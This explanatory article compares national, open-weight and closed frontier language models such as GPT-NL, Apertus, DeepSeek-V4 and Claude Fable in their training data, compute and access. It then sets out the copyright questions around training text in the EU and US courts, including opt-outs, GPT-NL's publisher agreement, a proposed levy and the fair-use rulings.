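# National, open-weight and capital-intensive AI models: how they differ in data, compute and access

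## Three ways to build a large language model

A large language model is a statistical model that learns to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, as do many tools for translating, summarising and programming. Governments now pay for models that serve their own languages and public services. Some companies publish efficient models for anyone to download, and a few spend billions of dollars on the most capable systems and sell access to them. Of the language models released since 2025, 39 per cent came from the United States, a little over 37 per cent from China and 8 per cent from Europe, according to a count by the research group Epoch AI cited in *Open en Europese taalmodellen bij de overheid* (Van der Weide, van Baalen and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Dutch interior ministry.

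### Text, chips and staff

Jesse van Oort works on GPT-NL, the Dutch national model project led by the applied research organisation TNO. In TNO's *Time setter story* (2026), van Oort explains that the model learns to predict which word is likely to come next by processing huge amounts of text. That text comes from web pages, forums, articles, scanned books and licensed collections.

Developers first cut the text into tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. According to the slides in TNO's *GPT-NL* (2026), the Dutch model can take in 4,096 tokens at once, or about 3,000 words. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 models can take in a million tokens, enough for several long novels.

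Developers train large language models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many simple calculations at once, because the processors in ordinary computers are too slow. TNO and its partners trained GPT-NL on 88 GPUs, a small number by industry standards.

Building a large language model depends on staff as much as on machines. GPT-NL has a team of about 25 people across several organisations. In TNO's progress report *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL* (2026), fifteen people sign the account of how the project collected its text. Lawyers advised on what the team could use. During the summer of training, staff worked a round-the-clock "babysitting" rota to keep the run going as smoothly as possible.

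### Pretraining and post-training

Pretraining is the long first stage. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then looks up the token that really came next and computes an error, the negative logarithm of the probability *p* that the model gave it:

loss = −log *p*

A model that gave the right token a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.7, and at one in a hundred the loss is about 4.6. The program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers in the direction that would have lowered the loss, then repeats the process on more text. GPT-NL's training made three passes through a collection of about 540 billion tokens, each taking roughly six weeks. DeepSeek pretrained the larger of its V4 models on 33 trillion tokens.

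A pretrained model can continue a text but cannot reliably answer a question. In an example from TNO, a pretrained model was asked in which year *The Godfather* first came out. It correctly gave 1972, but then continued with 1974, 1976, 1978 and so on into the 1990s. A list of even years is plausible text, and nothing in pretraining had taught the model to stop after the first one.

Post-training teaches this in shorter stages that build on one another. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of instructions paired with good responses. In preference tuning, developers adjust its tone and its handling of unsafe requests to match human judgements. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems, and training strengthens whatever led to success. In 2025, the GPT-NL team focused only on supervised fine-tuning.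 One pass through the examples took about twelve hours on 32 chips. Obtaining the examples was harder. People had written only about 10,000 by hand, and the team found some of them, such as those for simplifying a text, not good enough.

DeepSeek went much further, training a separate specialist model for each of several fields, including mathematics, coding and instruction-following. Each specialist went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. DeepSeek then trained a single model to reproduce the specialists' behaviour. This is a form of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

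### Weights, and what it takes to run them

Training produces a very large set of numbers, called the model's parameters or weights, which hold everything the model has learned in a form people can't read as text. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model and train it further without asking the developer. This is why much of the debate about AI policy concerns who gets the weights.

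Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference. The weights stay fixed, so the model does not learn from the conversation. It produces one token at a time, adding each to the text before computing the next, so every word of an answer requires computation.

Running a model also takes memory, because the chips must hold its weights while they work. In October 2026 the Indonesian technology company GoTo released a model with 27 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up 54 gigabytes. GoTo's chief data officer told The Business Times, in *GoTo makes its Indonesian-language AI available to the public*, that the model needs 55 to 65 gigabytes and fits on a single data-centre chip with 80. Storing each parameter less precisely makes the file smaller, and a compressed version of GoTo's model runs on one high-end consumer graphics card, with some loss of accuracy.

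DeepSeek's larger V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which most of the parameters are divided among specialised parts called experts, and only a few experts work on any given token. Each token uses 49 billion parameters, about 3 per cent of the total. This greatly reduces the computation per token but saves much less memory, because the next token may need different experts and all of them have to stay available. Even at half a byte per parameter, the whole model would take up about 800 gigabytes, the memory of ten 80-gigabyte chips. Downloading such a model costs almost nothing, but most households and many companies could not run it.

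Customers of a commercial service pay for this computation by the token. *Claude Fable 5.2*, from the American company Anthropic, lists a price of $8 per million tokens the customer sends and $40 per million the model produces. A reader who submits a 75,000-word book and gets back a 750-word summary pays about 84 cents, plus the price of any tokens the model uses for reasoning.

### Who pays, and what they hand over

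A national model is one that a state or group of states wholly or largely funds, usually to serve the country's languages and public services. According to Chavez (2024), in *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World*, governments most often say they want to protect a language, protect a culture, avoid reliance on foreign technology and help the economy. Chavez illustrates the cultural aim with a model for traditional Chinese that Taiwan's national academy released as a test version in 2023. When asked about National Day, it answered 1 October, which is China's national day, not Taiwan's. Its developers blamed unexpected uses and the tendency of such models to make things up. Chavez thinks training text from China probably made the problem worse.

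Apertus is a Swiss national model. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, build it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), and they trained it on the centre's Alps supercomputer. CSCS (2026) announced version 1.5, which can process images and sound as well as text, on 24 July 2026. Apertus is fully open. Its makers release the weights, the code, the documentation and either the training data or the recipe to rebuild it, under a licence that allows commercial use. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says it is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". The canton of Ticino already uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents without a commercial provider.

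The Netherlands has chosen tighter terms for GPT-NL. The state has put €13.5 million into it, according to the project's page, TNO's *GPT‑NL*. TNO builds it with the Netherlands Forensic Institute and SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and schools. They trained it from scratch on text whose owners had agreed and, according to Digital Government's *GPT-NL preparing for next phase* (2026), receive payment. TNO publishes the source code but gives out the weights only under a controlled licence, so that it knows who has them and can tell users about changes. Selected partners received a test version in February 2026. One of them, the Dutch national library (KB), expects a public version at the end of the year, though NL Times' *Dutch government agencies to pilot homegrown AI model GPT-NL* reports that only organisations, not private users, will be able to get it.

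An open-weight model is one whose weights others can download and run, even if they do not know what text it was trained on. DeepSeek, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, is the best-known developer of such models. It released a preview of its V4 models in 2026, with a large version called Pro and a smaller one called Flash. DeepSeek emphasises efficiency. When handling a million tokens of text, Pro needs 27 per cent as much computation per token as its predecessor. Chavez notes that free models tend to spread further than closed ones, and that companies also publish weights to escape closed providers' control over prices and terms. These reasons suit a developer just behind the leaders. DeepSeek-AI estimated that its model was about three to six months behind the best closed systems of the time, which is close enough to be useful to many people but perhaps too far behind for the company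 to charge top prices.

A frontier programme is a company's effort to build the most capable models, funded by billions in private capital. Anthropic, one of the leaders, announced in September 2025 that it had raised $13 billion in a single funding round. It needs revenue on a similar scale, so it sells access to its models and keeps the weights private. Fable 5.2, its strongest generally available model for technical work, is closed, so customers can use it only through Anthropic's own service or those of partners such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

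Anthropic keeps the weights back partly for commercial reasons and partly because it considers the model capable enough in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry that criminals could misuse it. Its safeguards pass many questions in those fields to weaker models. Vetted users can use the same system under a second name, Mythos. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version describes Fable and Mythos as two configurations of one model with different safeguards. This arrangement works only while outsiders do not have the weights. It also makes customers dependent on the seller. In 2026, Fable became unavailable for a time and Anthropic had to apologise.

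| Model | Who pays | Parameters | Release | What others receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 (Switzerland) | Public universities and the national supercomputing centre | 8 billion and 70 billion in the first release (2025) | 24 July 2026 | Weights, code, documentation, and the training data or its recipe |
| GPT-NL 1.0 (Netherlands) | Dutch state, €13.5 million | 26 billion | Test version, February 2026 | Code; weights on request, under licence |
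| DeepSeek-V4 (China) | DeepSeek, a private company | Pro 1.6 trillion (49 billion active); Flash 284 billion (13 billion active) | 2026, as a preview | Weights to download |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (United States) | Anthropic, with private capital | Not public | November 2026 | Paid access to Fable; Mythos for vetted users |

### Where the categories overlap

The categories can overlap because "national" refers to the source of funding, "open-weight" to what outsiders get, and "frontier" to ambition and budget. Apertus, for example, is both national and open-weight.

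Many national models also start from another developer's weights. Taiwan's government built its model TAIDE, a $7.4 million project, by further training the Llama models of the American company Meta. Singapore trained the first version of SEA-LION, its model for Southeast Asian languages, from scratch, then based the second on Llama and the third on Google's Gemma. Starting from existing weights saves a lot of training time. GoTo, which also built its Indonesian model on Gemma, needed five days of further training on 64 chips and three more days of instruction training, while GPT-NL's pretraining ran from June to December. GoTo is a private company, so its model does not count as national, though universities and government agencies helped gather the text. But builders who start from Google's or Meta's weights inherit whatever those companies trained on, so GPT-NL's makers copied only the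 design of Llama 3 and trained every weight themselves.

Publishing weights is no longer a sign that a developer is poorly funded. The Brussels Times' *French company launches AI model Olala as rival to US and Chinese competitors* values the French developer Mistral at more than €20 billion, and Mistral announced a funding round of €1.7 billion in September 2025. Its Large 4 model has about a trillion parameters and was built in the company's own European data centres with thousands of Nvidia chips; the weights went online on 29 October 2026, according to Dutchcowboys' *Mistral Large 4*. Mistral is a commercial developer, but it has also had some public support, as the French government backed its early fundraising.

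Frontier companies also give some models away. Google sells its Gemini models as a closed service but publishes the smaller Gemma models, which Singapore and GoTo built on. A company can therefore compete with a national project and also supply the model that project builds on.

It is more useful to ask whose text a model learned from, whose chips trained it and now run it, and who may use it. The answers may not all place a model in the same category. GoTo's model learned Indonesian from local text, but it was built on a model trained on text that an American company selected from around the world, and anyone may download the result. Developers also have to obtain text before they can train on it. In 2024, the KB joined the board through which owners supply material to GPT-NL, and pretraining did not begin until June 2025.

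## Which text a publicly funded model may train on

Most text on the internet is under copyright. Copyright applies automatically when a person writes something down, and in Europe it generally lasts until 70 years after the author's death. A developer who trains a model copies each text several times to collect, clean and store it. In the EU, this copying requires either the copyright owner's permission or a legal exception.

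The Swiss national project, Apertus, used text from the open web unless the site had objected (opt-out), while the Dutch national project, GPT-NL, used text only if the owner had agreed (opt-in). Owners could agree by signing a contract or by publishing under a licence that lets anyone reuse the work.

### The EU exception for text and data mining

Text and data mining means using a computer to look for patterns in large amounts of material. The EU's 2019 directive on copyright in the digital single market contains two exceptions for it. Article 3 lets research organisations and heritage institutions mine works for scientific research, and copyright owners cannot opt out. Article 4 lets anyone mine works for any purpose, including commercial products, unless the owner opts out. Both articles apply only to works that the developer can lawfully access, so neither permits bypassing a paywall.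 American developers rely instead on fair use, an argument that US courts are still testing.

Public funding does not by itself put a project under Article 3. The Dutch state asked TNO to offer GPT-NL to companies as well as give it to researchers for free. UKB (2025), the partnership of Dutch university libraries, advised its members that this commercial side puts the project under Article 4, even though TNO is a research organisation. Copyright holders therefore have the right to keep their texts out of the training data.

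UKB followed the prevailing view that training a language model counts as text and data mining, but noted that several lawsuits dispute this. If the courts reject that view, developers will need permission before training. Little would change for GPT-NL, since its developers already ask for permission. A model like Apertus would lose the legal basis for most of its training text, at least in the EU.

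It is also unclear how a developer should recognise an objection. Under Article 4, the owner of a public web page has to object in a machine-readable form. The usual form is robots.txt, a small file that tells automated visitors which pages they may fetch. But van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026) point out in *GPT-NL Public Corpus* that the law accepts other machine-readable forms, and that no tool finds all of them with an acceptable error rate. Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes copies of much of the web, obeys robots.txt, but the Dutch team decided that this was not enough and left out almost all of Common Crawl's text.

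### Applying objections to old copies of the web

The Swiss team relied on robots.txt, but first had to solve the problem of sites that began blocking AI crawlers only after their pages had been archived. Few website owners in 2016 had any reason to object to AI training. Many news sites now block AI companies' crawlers, but the archives that developers use still contain their older pages. A developer who honoured only the robots.txt file in place when each page was copied would keep ten years of articles from a newspaper that now blocks AI crawlers.

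*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025), the project's technical report, describes how the team applied later objections to earlier copies of web pages. The team took the top million English-language web domains in its data and the top million in other languages, then checked each site's robots.txt file as of January 2025. If the file blocked AI crawlers, the team deleted the site's pages from all the crawls made between 2013 and 2024. A newspaper that first blocked AI crawlers in 2024 would therefore have its 2015 articles removed too.

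Excluding sites that block crawlers removed about 8 per cent of the English tokens and 4 per cent of those in other languages. The loss may matter more than the percentages suggest, because professional publishers are especially likely to block crawlers and their text is better than most text on the web.

The method goes further than the usual practice, but it has gaps. An owner who objected in February 2025 was too late for this version of the model, and the check covered only the sites on the two lists. Whoever runs a website controls its robots.txt file, and that is often not the author. A novelist or newspaper therefore cannot use the file to keep a chapter posted by a fan on a forum, or an article copied by another site, out of the training data.

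Further filters removed personal information and toxic text. Apertus trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, and about 40 per cent of the text was not in English. The team also checked the licences of the examples it used in post-training. Switzerland is not in the EU, but the team designed these steps to meet the data rules of the EU's AI Act, which also requires developers to publish a summary of their training data.

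### Keeping the model from reciting its sources

Even a lawful collection of text can cause problems if the model repeats it word for word. A model trained many times on the same article may learn to reproduce the rest from its opening sentence, and a user could then get the article without paying the publisher. Apertus makes this harder by training with a variant of the Goldfish objective, which Hans and colleagues proposed in 2024.

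In ordinary pretraining, every token counts towards the loss. The Goldfish method leaves some of them out:

loss = −(1/*N*) Σ *gᵢ* log *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to token *i*, *gᵢ* is 0 if the program skips token *i* and 1 otherwise, and *N* is the number of tokens not skipped. The model still reads the skipped tokens as context for later words, but training does not correct its predictions of them.

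If the program skips "northern" in the sentence "The harbour master closed the northern lock at dawn on Friday", the model still learns in training that "lock" is likely after "closed the northern", but nothing teaches it to put "northern" after "closed the". If a user later types "The harbour master closed the", the model has to predict the next word from the general patterns of English. It might produce "gate" or "port", and the rest of its text would then diverge from the original sentence.

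The program has to skip the same words every time a passage appears. If it chose them at random, the model would learn the skipped words when the passage appeared again. Hans and colleagues therefore chose which words to skip with a fixed rule, computed from the tokens just before each one.

Skipping a few tokens in training is enough to make a model unlikely to reproduce a passage word for word. If the program skips one token in fifty, a passage of 500 tokens has ten gaps. If the model has an even chance of guessing each missing token, it has a one in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right. The model should learn almost as much as it otherwise would, because the other 98 per cent of tokens still count.

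A memorisation test gives the model the opening of a passage from its training data and compares the continuation with the original. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that their method largely prevented word-for-word recall, even of passages the model had been trained on 128 times, without reducing performance on other tasks.

The protection is weaker when the web contains slightly different copies of the same text. An extra line break or a changed heading can alter the tokens the rule uses, so the gaps fall in different places and the model may learn from one copy what it skipped in the other. The method also does not stop a model from paraphrasing an article or repeating its facts, which may be what a news publisher worries about most.

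### GPT-NL's agreement with Dutch publishers

The Dutch team approached the text owners instead. Computable, a Dutch IT magazine, describes three steps for joining. The supplier and the project first agree on licence terms, which let the supplier keep ownership of its text, for instance. They then meet to discuss the details and sign a "content contributor agreement". The supplier sends its texts through a secure link, and the developers remove any personal data. After a closing conversation, the supplier can join the Content Board, which gives owners a say in the project.

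The most important agreement is with the news publishers. TNO announced on 17 July 2025 that members of the trade association NDP Nieuwsmedia would supply articles from more than 30 national and regional titles (*Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL*, 2025). The news agency ANP joined as well. The archive covers 25 years of news, according to slides by GPT-NL (2026).

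Training had begun a month earlier, so the model saw the new text only from its second pass through the data. *System Architecture Document* (De Oliveira Filho, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025), TNO's account of the training, shows that the late deliveries raised the amount of Dutch text the team rated as high quality from 14.9 billion tokens in the first pass to 46.2 billion afterwards.

News publishers had more reason to hesitate than most suppliers because AI companies had already copied their articles without paying, and chatbots now summarize the news almost for free. TNO writes in its progress report that the talks led to extra safeguards against extracting licensed articles from the model.

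The publishers received no money up front. GPT-NL said in slides from September 2025 that paying for the text in advance would cost millions of euros, which the project could not afford. Instead, the text's owners get half of the revenue from commercial licences, and the other half pays for further work on the model. Researchers get the model for free, so the publishers' income depends entirely on commercial sales. If licences brought in €1 million a year after costs, the owners would share €500,000. Split evenly among 30 news titles, that would be less than €17,000 each, even if no other supplier took a share.

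According to the Dutch authors' union, cited in Open Future's *GPT-NL respects copyright* (2026), nobody has made clear whether or how publishers will pass money on to the journalists who wrote the articles.

TNO first planned to let suppliers join and leave freely, but it cannot simply delete an article from a trained model because the article's influence is spread over billions of weights. Retraining without it would take months on a supercomputer, and every customer would have to switch to the new version. When a supplier leaves, either TNO now takes measures to keep the supplier's text from reappearing in the model's answers, or the supplier keeps receiving its share until a new version replaces the old one. The team says it does not want suppliers to be locked in. The same published terms apply to every supplier.

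Some public institutions liked the project but could not join. In 2025 the directors of the university libraries said they did not object to GPT-NL using scientific articles under the most permissive open licences. SURF, which had asked them for material from university archives, would have liked more, but UKB's copyright group advised against handing over anything else. Universities cannot license the other material because they do not own the copyright. Students own the copyright in their theses, doctoral candidates or their publishers own it in dissertations, and publishers own it in the paywalled articles that Dutch law lets universities share after six months.

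The group also rejected treating silence as agreement. As far as it knew, no student had ever opted out, but no university had told students they could or given them a way to do so. Under Article 4 alone, a developer might well be free to mine those theses. The group thought a university that approved this afterwards would fail in its duty of care. It set out options for future theses, such as asking each student for permission or publishing a thesis only if the student accepts its use for AI training.

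### What openly licensed text can supply

GPT-NL's contracts cover only a small part of its training text. The rest comes from the GPT-NL Public Corpus, which anyone can download and reuse. It contains 36.4 billion tokens of Dutch, 207 billion of English, 48 billion mostly of German and Danish, and 232 billion of computer code. The team added about 25 billion Dutch tokens from the news publishers and other partners, and publishes only descriptions of that part. Of the 549 billion tokens in total, the team used about 540 billion for training and held back 2 per cent to check the model's progress.

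Van Oort and colleagues set strict rules for the public part. They accept works whose copyright has expired, works under CC0, where the author gives up all rights, and works under CC BY, which requires only credit. They exclude works under licences that forbid commercial use or adaptations. For computer code, they accept four common, permissive types of licence.

They also exclude Wikipedia. Its licence, CC BY-SA, requires anyone who adapts the text to share the result on the same terms. The team assumed that a language model might legally count as an adaptation of its training text, partly because models can memorise pieces of it. The whole model might then have to be released under Wikipedia's licence. Anyone could then copy and distribute it for free, which would leave TNO little to sell and the publishers little revenue to share.

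Paul Keller, who wrote the analysis for the digital policy think tank Open Future, finds this exclusion hard to understand. Citing 2024 work by the legal scholars Senftleben and Szkalej, he argues that the share-alike condition does not apply to a model's weights. No court has settled this question. If Keller is right, GPT-NL unnecessarily gave up one of the best general sources of Dutch text.

The team tried to make up some of the loss with Wikidata, a database of facts that anyone may use freely. Wikidata stores facts in three parts, such as "Willem-Alexander", "noble title" and "Prince of Orange". A script turned each fact into a Dutch sentence, and Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, rewrote the sentences to make them less repetitive. The team then removed trivial facts and private people who have no Wikipedia page. This produced 1.3 billion tokens, though van Oort and colleagues admit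 the writing is not as good as a person's.

The web supplied even less. With Belgian and Dutch partners, the team searched seven Common Crawl collections for openly licensed pages and found 2.76 billion tokens of Dutch. Many of the licence labels were misleading. For example, a note at the foot of a page might cover only the icons and not the text. The team kept only sites whose licence applied throughout and appeared in the header or footer, and checked the largest sites by hand, which left about 37 million words.

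| Source of Dutch text in the GPT-NL Public Corpus | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|
| Municipal council documents | 14.1 |
| YouTube transcripts, machine-translated into Dutch | 6.2 |
| Official government announcements | 2.8 |
| Other open government documents | 2.6 |
| Out-of-copyright texts from the national library | 2.4 |
| Court rulings | 2.3 |
| Parliamentary documents | 1.3 |
| Sentences made from Wikidata | 1.3 |
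| National archives | 1.1 |
| Openly licensed web pages | 0.04 |
| All other sources | 2.3 |
| Total | 36.4 |

Almost two thirds of this Dutch text comes from councils, government, parliament and the courts. Such careful prose suits a model for officials, but it includes few recipes, football reports or arguments between friends. Much of the remainder is old or damaged. De Oliveira Filho and colleagues put the error rate in the scanned national archives at about 8 per cent and rated the YouTube transcripts as low quality. One transcript is a machine translation, in unnatural Dutch, of a video about bitcoin prices.

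The news archives add recent events and everyday subjects. Even with them, Dutch makes up only 61 billion tokens, about 11 per cent of the total, so the team repeated Dutch text more often in training to give it more weight. GPT-NL's rules excluded HPLT, an EU-funded collection of web text that contains more than 150 billion tokens of Dutch.

### What the restrictions cost

In June 2026 Edwin Rijgersberg, who had led the Netherlands Forensic Institute's part of the project until September 2025, published a blog post about GPT-NL's test scores, which TNO had included in its technical document without drawing much attention to them. He compared GPT-NL on four Dutch tests with GPT-3.5 (the model behind the first ChatGPT), Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and Mistral Small 3.2. At least two of the three beat GPT-NL on every test, although none was built specifically for Dutch.

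Keller then added Apertus-8B, the version of Apertus with 8 billion parameters, because its makers also respect owners' objections but do use the open web. It beat GPT-NL on all four tests with less than a third of the parameters.

| Dutch test | Task | GPT-NL | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScaLA | Decide whether a sentence is grammatical (0 means guessing) | 19 | Higher |
| SQuAD | Answer a question about a given passage | 51 | Higher |
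| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions (0 means guessing) | 2 | 41 |
| WikiLingua | Summarise a text (about 61 is the practical minimum) | 61 | Higher |

The gap is widest on MMLU, a test of knowledge, where Apertus scores close to GPT-3.5. In GPT-NL's defence, its makers never wanted a model that knows a lot. Van Oort and colleagues argue that a language model is most useful when it explains information from a reliable source it is given, because a model that answers from memory often makes things up. The test format may also have lowered GPT-NL's score, since the model had to reply with a single letter, which de Oliveira Filho and colleagues name as a difficulty. GPT-NL answered about 60 per cent of easy English science questions correctly.

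But TNO built GPT-NL to summarise and to answer questions about a given text, and Apertus did better on these tasks as well. Saskia Lensink, the project's product manager, said in February 2026 that GPT-NL already summarised better than some older models. The public test gives little support for that, since GPT-NL's score of 61 is about the same as that of a small model that cannot summarise Dutch.

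As Keller himself says, these scores cannot show that the copyright rules caused the gap. A controlled experiment would train two models that differ only in the permission rule, but GPT-NL and Apertus differ in almost everything else too. GPT-NL processed 1.9 trillion tokens in training, many of them three times over, while Apertus processed 15 trillion, about eight times as many. Part of that difference comes from the copyright rules, which left GPT-NL with less text, and part comes from the Dutch project's much smaller computing budget, which would have limited the model even if it had used the whole web.

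In a fairer comparison, TNO gave the same post-training examples to GPT-NL and to Olmo 2, a fully open American model with 32 billion parameters that was trained on about six times as much text, much of it from the web. Olmo was only slightly better on TNO's internal test of tasks such as summarising and answering questions, which suggests that good examples can make up for much of the missing text. But the test questions came from the same sources as the examples. GPT-NL still did poorly after post-training on EuroEval, the independent collection that includes the four Dutch tests.

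The published scores were also provisional. The comparison with Apertus used scores from after pretraining but before the final instruction training, and the better internal results come from a version that had completed only two of the three passes. Rijgersberg expected instruction training to improve the scores only a little.

TNO planned a wider release for the second half of 2026, which would let outsiders check this. In late November its project page still described access under a controlled licence, and its recent news was about a test in the newsrooms of the publisher DPG Media. The December 2025 scores therefore remain the best public evidence of how well the model works.

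Fan and colleagues (2025), some of whom also worked on Apertus, came much closer to a controlled experiment. They trained small models of 1.5 billion parameters with and without the sites that had opted out by January 2025, and called the difference in performance the "data compliance gap". The gap was close to zero for general knowledge. But in specialised fields such as biomedicine, where a few large publishers hold much of the best text, excluding that text made the models worse. They also trained a compliant model further on the text it had missed, to see what a developer could gain by licensing that text later.

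Respecting opt-outs therefore seems to reduce a general model's performance very little, at least at that size and with the opt-outs in place in early 2025. More sites may have blocked crawlers since, and a larger model might make better use of the missing text. Fan and colleagues did not test an opt-in rule, which removes far more text. Nobody has properly measured how much that lowers performance, but GPT-NL's scores suggest that the drop is large. For a national library planning a medical assistant, the same study suggests that a few contracts with medical publishers may help more than a great deal of ordinary web text.

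### A levy instead of permission

Keller thinks the Dutch agreement fails by its own standard, because half the revenue from a model that few people buy is worth very little. The companies that earn the most from AI have no reason to sign such an agreement. Contracts also favour large publishers, which have lawyers and can offer archives, over individual authors, whom developers are unlikely to approach one by one.

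He proposes a levy instead. Companies that earn money from a model trained on publicly available text would have to pay part of that revenue into a fund. In return, developers could train on that text without asking permission. Owners would lose the right to opt out under Article 4 but would get a right to payment that they could not sign away. The fund would also support public-interest media, heritage institutions and open projects, which supply much of the training text and usually have nobody to negotiate for them.

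Keller notes that the GPT-NL agreement already works a little like this. It pools the money, shares it among suppliers according to how much their material is used, and pays out only when the model earns revenue. But suppliers chose to take part, and developers who do not want to pay can stay out, so only legislation could bring in the largest companies.

Rightholders have opposed such levies. At present a publisher can refuse to license its text or hold out for a better price, and a levy would remove both options. This matters most to publishers whose readers may turn to a chatbot instead of their website, since a payment from a shared fund might not cover the lost subscriptions. A levy also would not help a student who does not want her thesis in an AI model at any price. Keller responds that owners would keep their exclusive rights over inference. A company whose chatbot looks up this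 morning's newspaper to answer a question would still need a licence from the newspaper. That protects new reporting but offers less to a novelist whose books the model has already been trained on.

Keller also leaves open the rate of the levy and how to divide the money between, say, a national newspaper and a volunteer who writes for Wikipedia. Individual authors would probably gain the most, because they now get nothing and have little power to refuse the use of their work. Large publishers would give up the most, since some of them can already sell their archives to AI companies through individual contracts.

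## Where commercial developers get their training data

Large publishers can sell their archives through individual contracts because a few AI companies have the money to buy them. Those companies still took most of their training text from the open web without asking permission, and they describe that text in far less detail than the Dutch and Swiss teams describe theirs.

### What developers disclose

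DeepSeek describes its training text in one paragraph of *DeepSeek-V4*. The company collected more than 32 trillion tokens, about sixty times as many as the GPT-NL team. The paper lists web pages, mathematics, computer code and long documents, and the company gave priority to scientific papers and technical reports. It also removed pages that software had produced in bulk from templates, because training on too much machine-written text can make models worse, a problem researchers call model collapse.

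DeepSeek names no website, publisher or licence, so readers cannot tell whether it obeyed robots.txt, removed sites that later objected or paid for any data. This matters more because the company prioritised scientific papers, and academic publishers own the copyright in many of them.

OpenAI, which sells access to its best models and keeps their weights private, is hardly more specific about its training data. According to Playtech's *OpenAI, supărat că altcineva i-a „copiat tema*, a Romanian news article, the company lists publicly available information, licensed data, and material that users and researchers provide or generate. In a statement that California requires, it adds that its datasets may include copyrighted works. DeepSeek lets anyone download its model but, like OpenAI, keeps its training text secret.

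A lawsuit that three authors brought against Anthropic made public how the company acquired books. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) describes Anthropic downloading millions of copyrighted books from pirate sites. IP Update, a legal news blog, puts the number at more than seven million. Anthropic also bought printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. It wanted a permanent library of, in its own words, "all the books in the world". At an average of 75,000 words per book, seven million books would contain about 700 billion tokens, more than GPT-NL's entire collection.

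### Fair use in the California courts

Fair use, on which American developers rely, is a defence in the Copyright Act that allows some copying without permission, for instance for criticism, teaching or research. A judge weighs four factors:

1. The purpose of the copying. A commercial purpose counts against the copier. A "transformative" one, which puts the work to a new use, counts in the copier's favour.
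2. The nature of the work. Factual writing gets less protection than fiction.
3. How much the copier took, compared with what the purpose required.
4. The effect on the market for the original.

There is no formula for combining them, but the first and fourth usually decide a case.

On 23 June 2025 Judge William Alsup applied these factors separately to each of Anthropic's uses of books. According to *Landmark Ruling on AI Copyright*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, he ruled that training a language model on the books was fair use because the model produces new text. Scanning printed books was also fair use because each scan replaced a paper copy that Anthropic had bought and then threw away. Keeping a library of pirated copies was not fair use. Publishers Weekly reported that Alsup called the training "exceedingly transformative", but this did not excuse how the company had obtained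 the pirated copies.

Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria, of the same court, ruled for Meta in a similar case, *Kadrey v. Meta*, but only on the evidence in front of him. He warned that "market dilution" could defeat fair use in a better-prepared case. For example, if a model learns from thousands of romance novels and users then generate thousands more at almost no cost, a working novelist may sell fewer books even though none of the new ones copies an existing one. Alsup had rejected this kind of argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching children to write well creates more competitors for authors. Neither ruling binds other judges, but the disagreement matters because it concerns the fourth factor and because every successful text generator produces competing text.

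Anthropic still faced a trial over the pirated library, but in September 2025 it agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, and the court gave final approval in July 2026. The settlement covers roughly half a million books, at about $3,000 each before lawyers' fees. Many of the other files were duplicates, or books whose owners had not registered the copyright in time to join the case. A jury could have awarded up to $150,000 per book for deliberate infringement, or more than $70 billion in total. The settlement was less than an eighth of what Anthropic raised from investors that same month. It covers only past copying, so Anthropic gets no licence to train on those books in future, and it sets no precedent for anyone else.

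### The first ruling by an appeals court

*Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* concerned a much simpler kind of AI. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal database whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in each judgment. Anyone may copy the judgments, but not necessarily the headnotes. ROSS, a start-up, wanted to build a competing search tool and asked to license Westlaw's content. Thomson Reuters refused, and ROSS got its training material through a contractor, according to Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026).

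The contractor wrote about 25,000 memos. Each contained a legal question and several passages from judgments, some of which answered it better than others. The contractor used thousands of headnotes to word the questions. ROSS trained its tool on the memos. The tool searched about ten million judgments and returned existing passages from them. It never showed users a headnote.

On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit became the first federal appeals court to decide a fair-use case about AI training, ruling against ROSS. According to National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training*, the court found the purpose commercial and "minimally transformative, at best", since ROSS wanted to replace Westlaw with a product that did the same job. The factual nature of the headnotes favoured ROSS, but only slightly. ROSS had copied whole headnotes when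 it could have worked from the free judgments, and the court held that ease, unlike necessity, does not justify copying.

On the fourth factor, the judges found harm to two markets. One was legal research, where ROSS competed with Westlaw, and the other, according to Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training*, was a developing market for licensing headnotes as training data. Both California judges had refused to count lost training licences as harm. The objection to counting them is that the argument is circular, because an owner loses a fee only if the copier needed a licence, which is what the court has to decide. But if other courts follow the Third Circuit, every licence a developer buys becomes evidence against developers who did not buy one.

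The judges called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case", National Law Review's *Headnote to Self* reports, and set generative AI apart in a footnote. A developer of a general language model can argue that its product serves a different purpose from a novel or a newspaper, and that no free substitute exists for the text it needs. The second argument depends partly on experiments. Fan and colleagues found that a small model loses little general knowledge when developers exclude sites that opted out, which could help a publisher argue that the copying was unnecessary.

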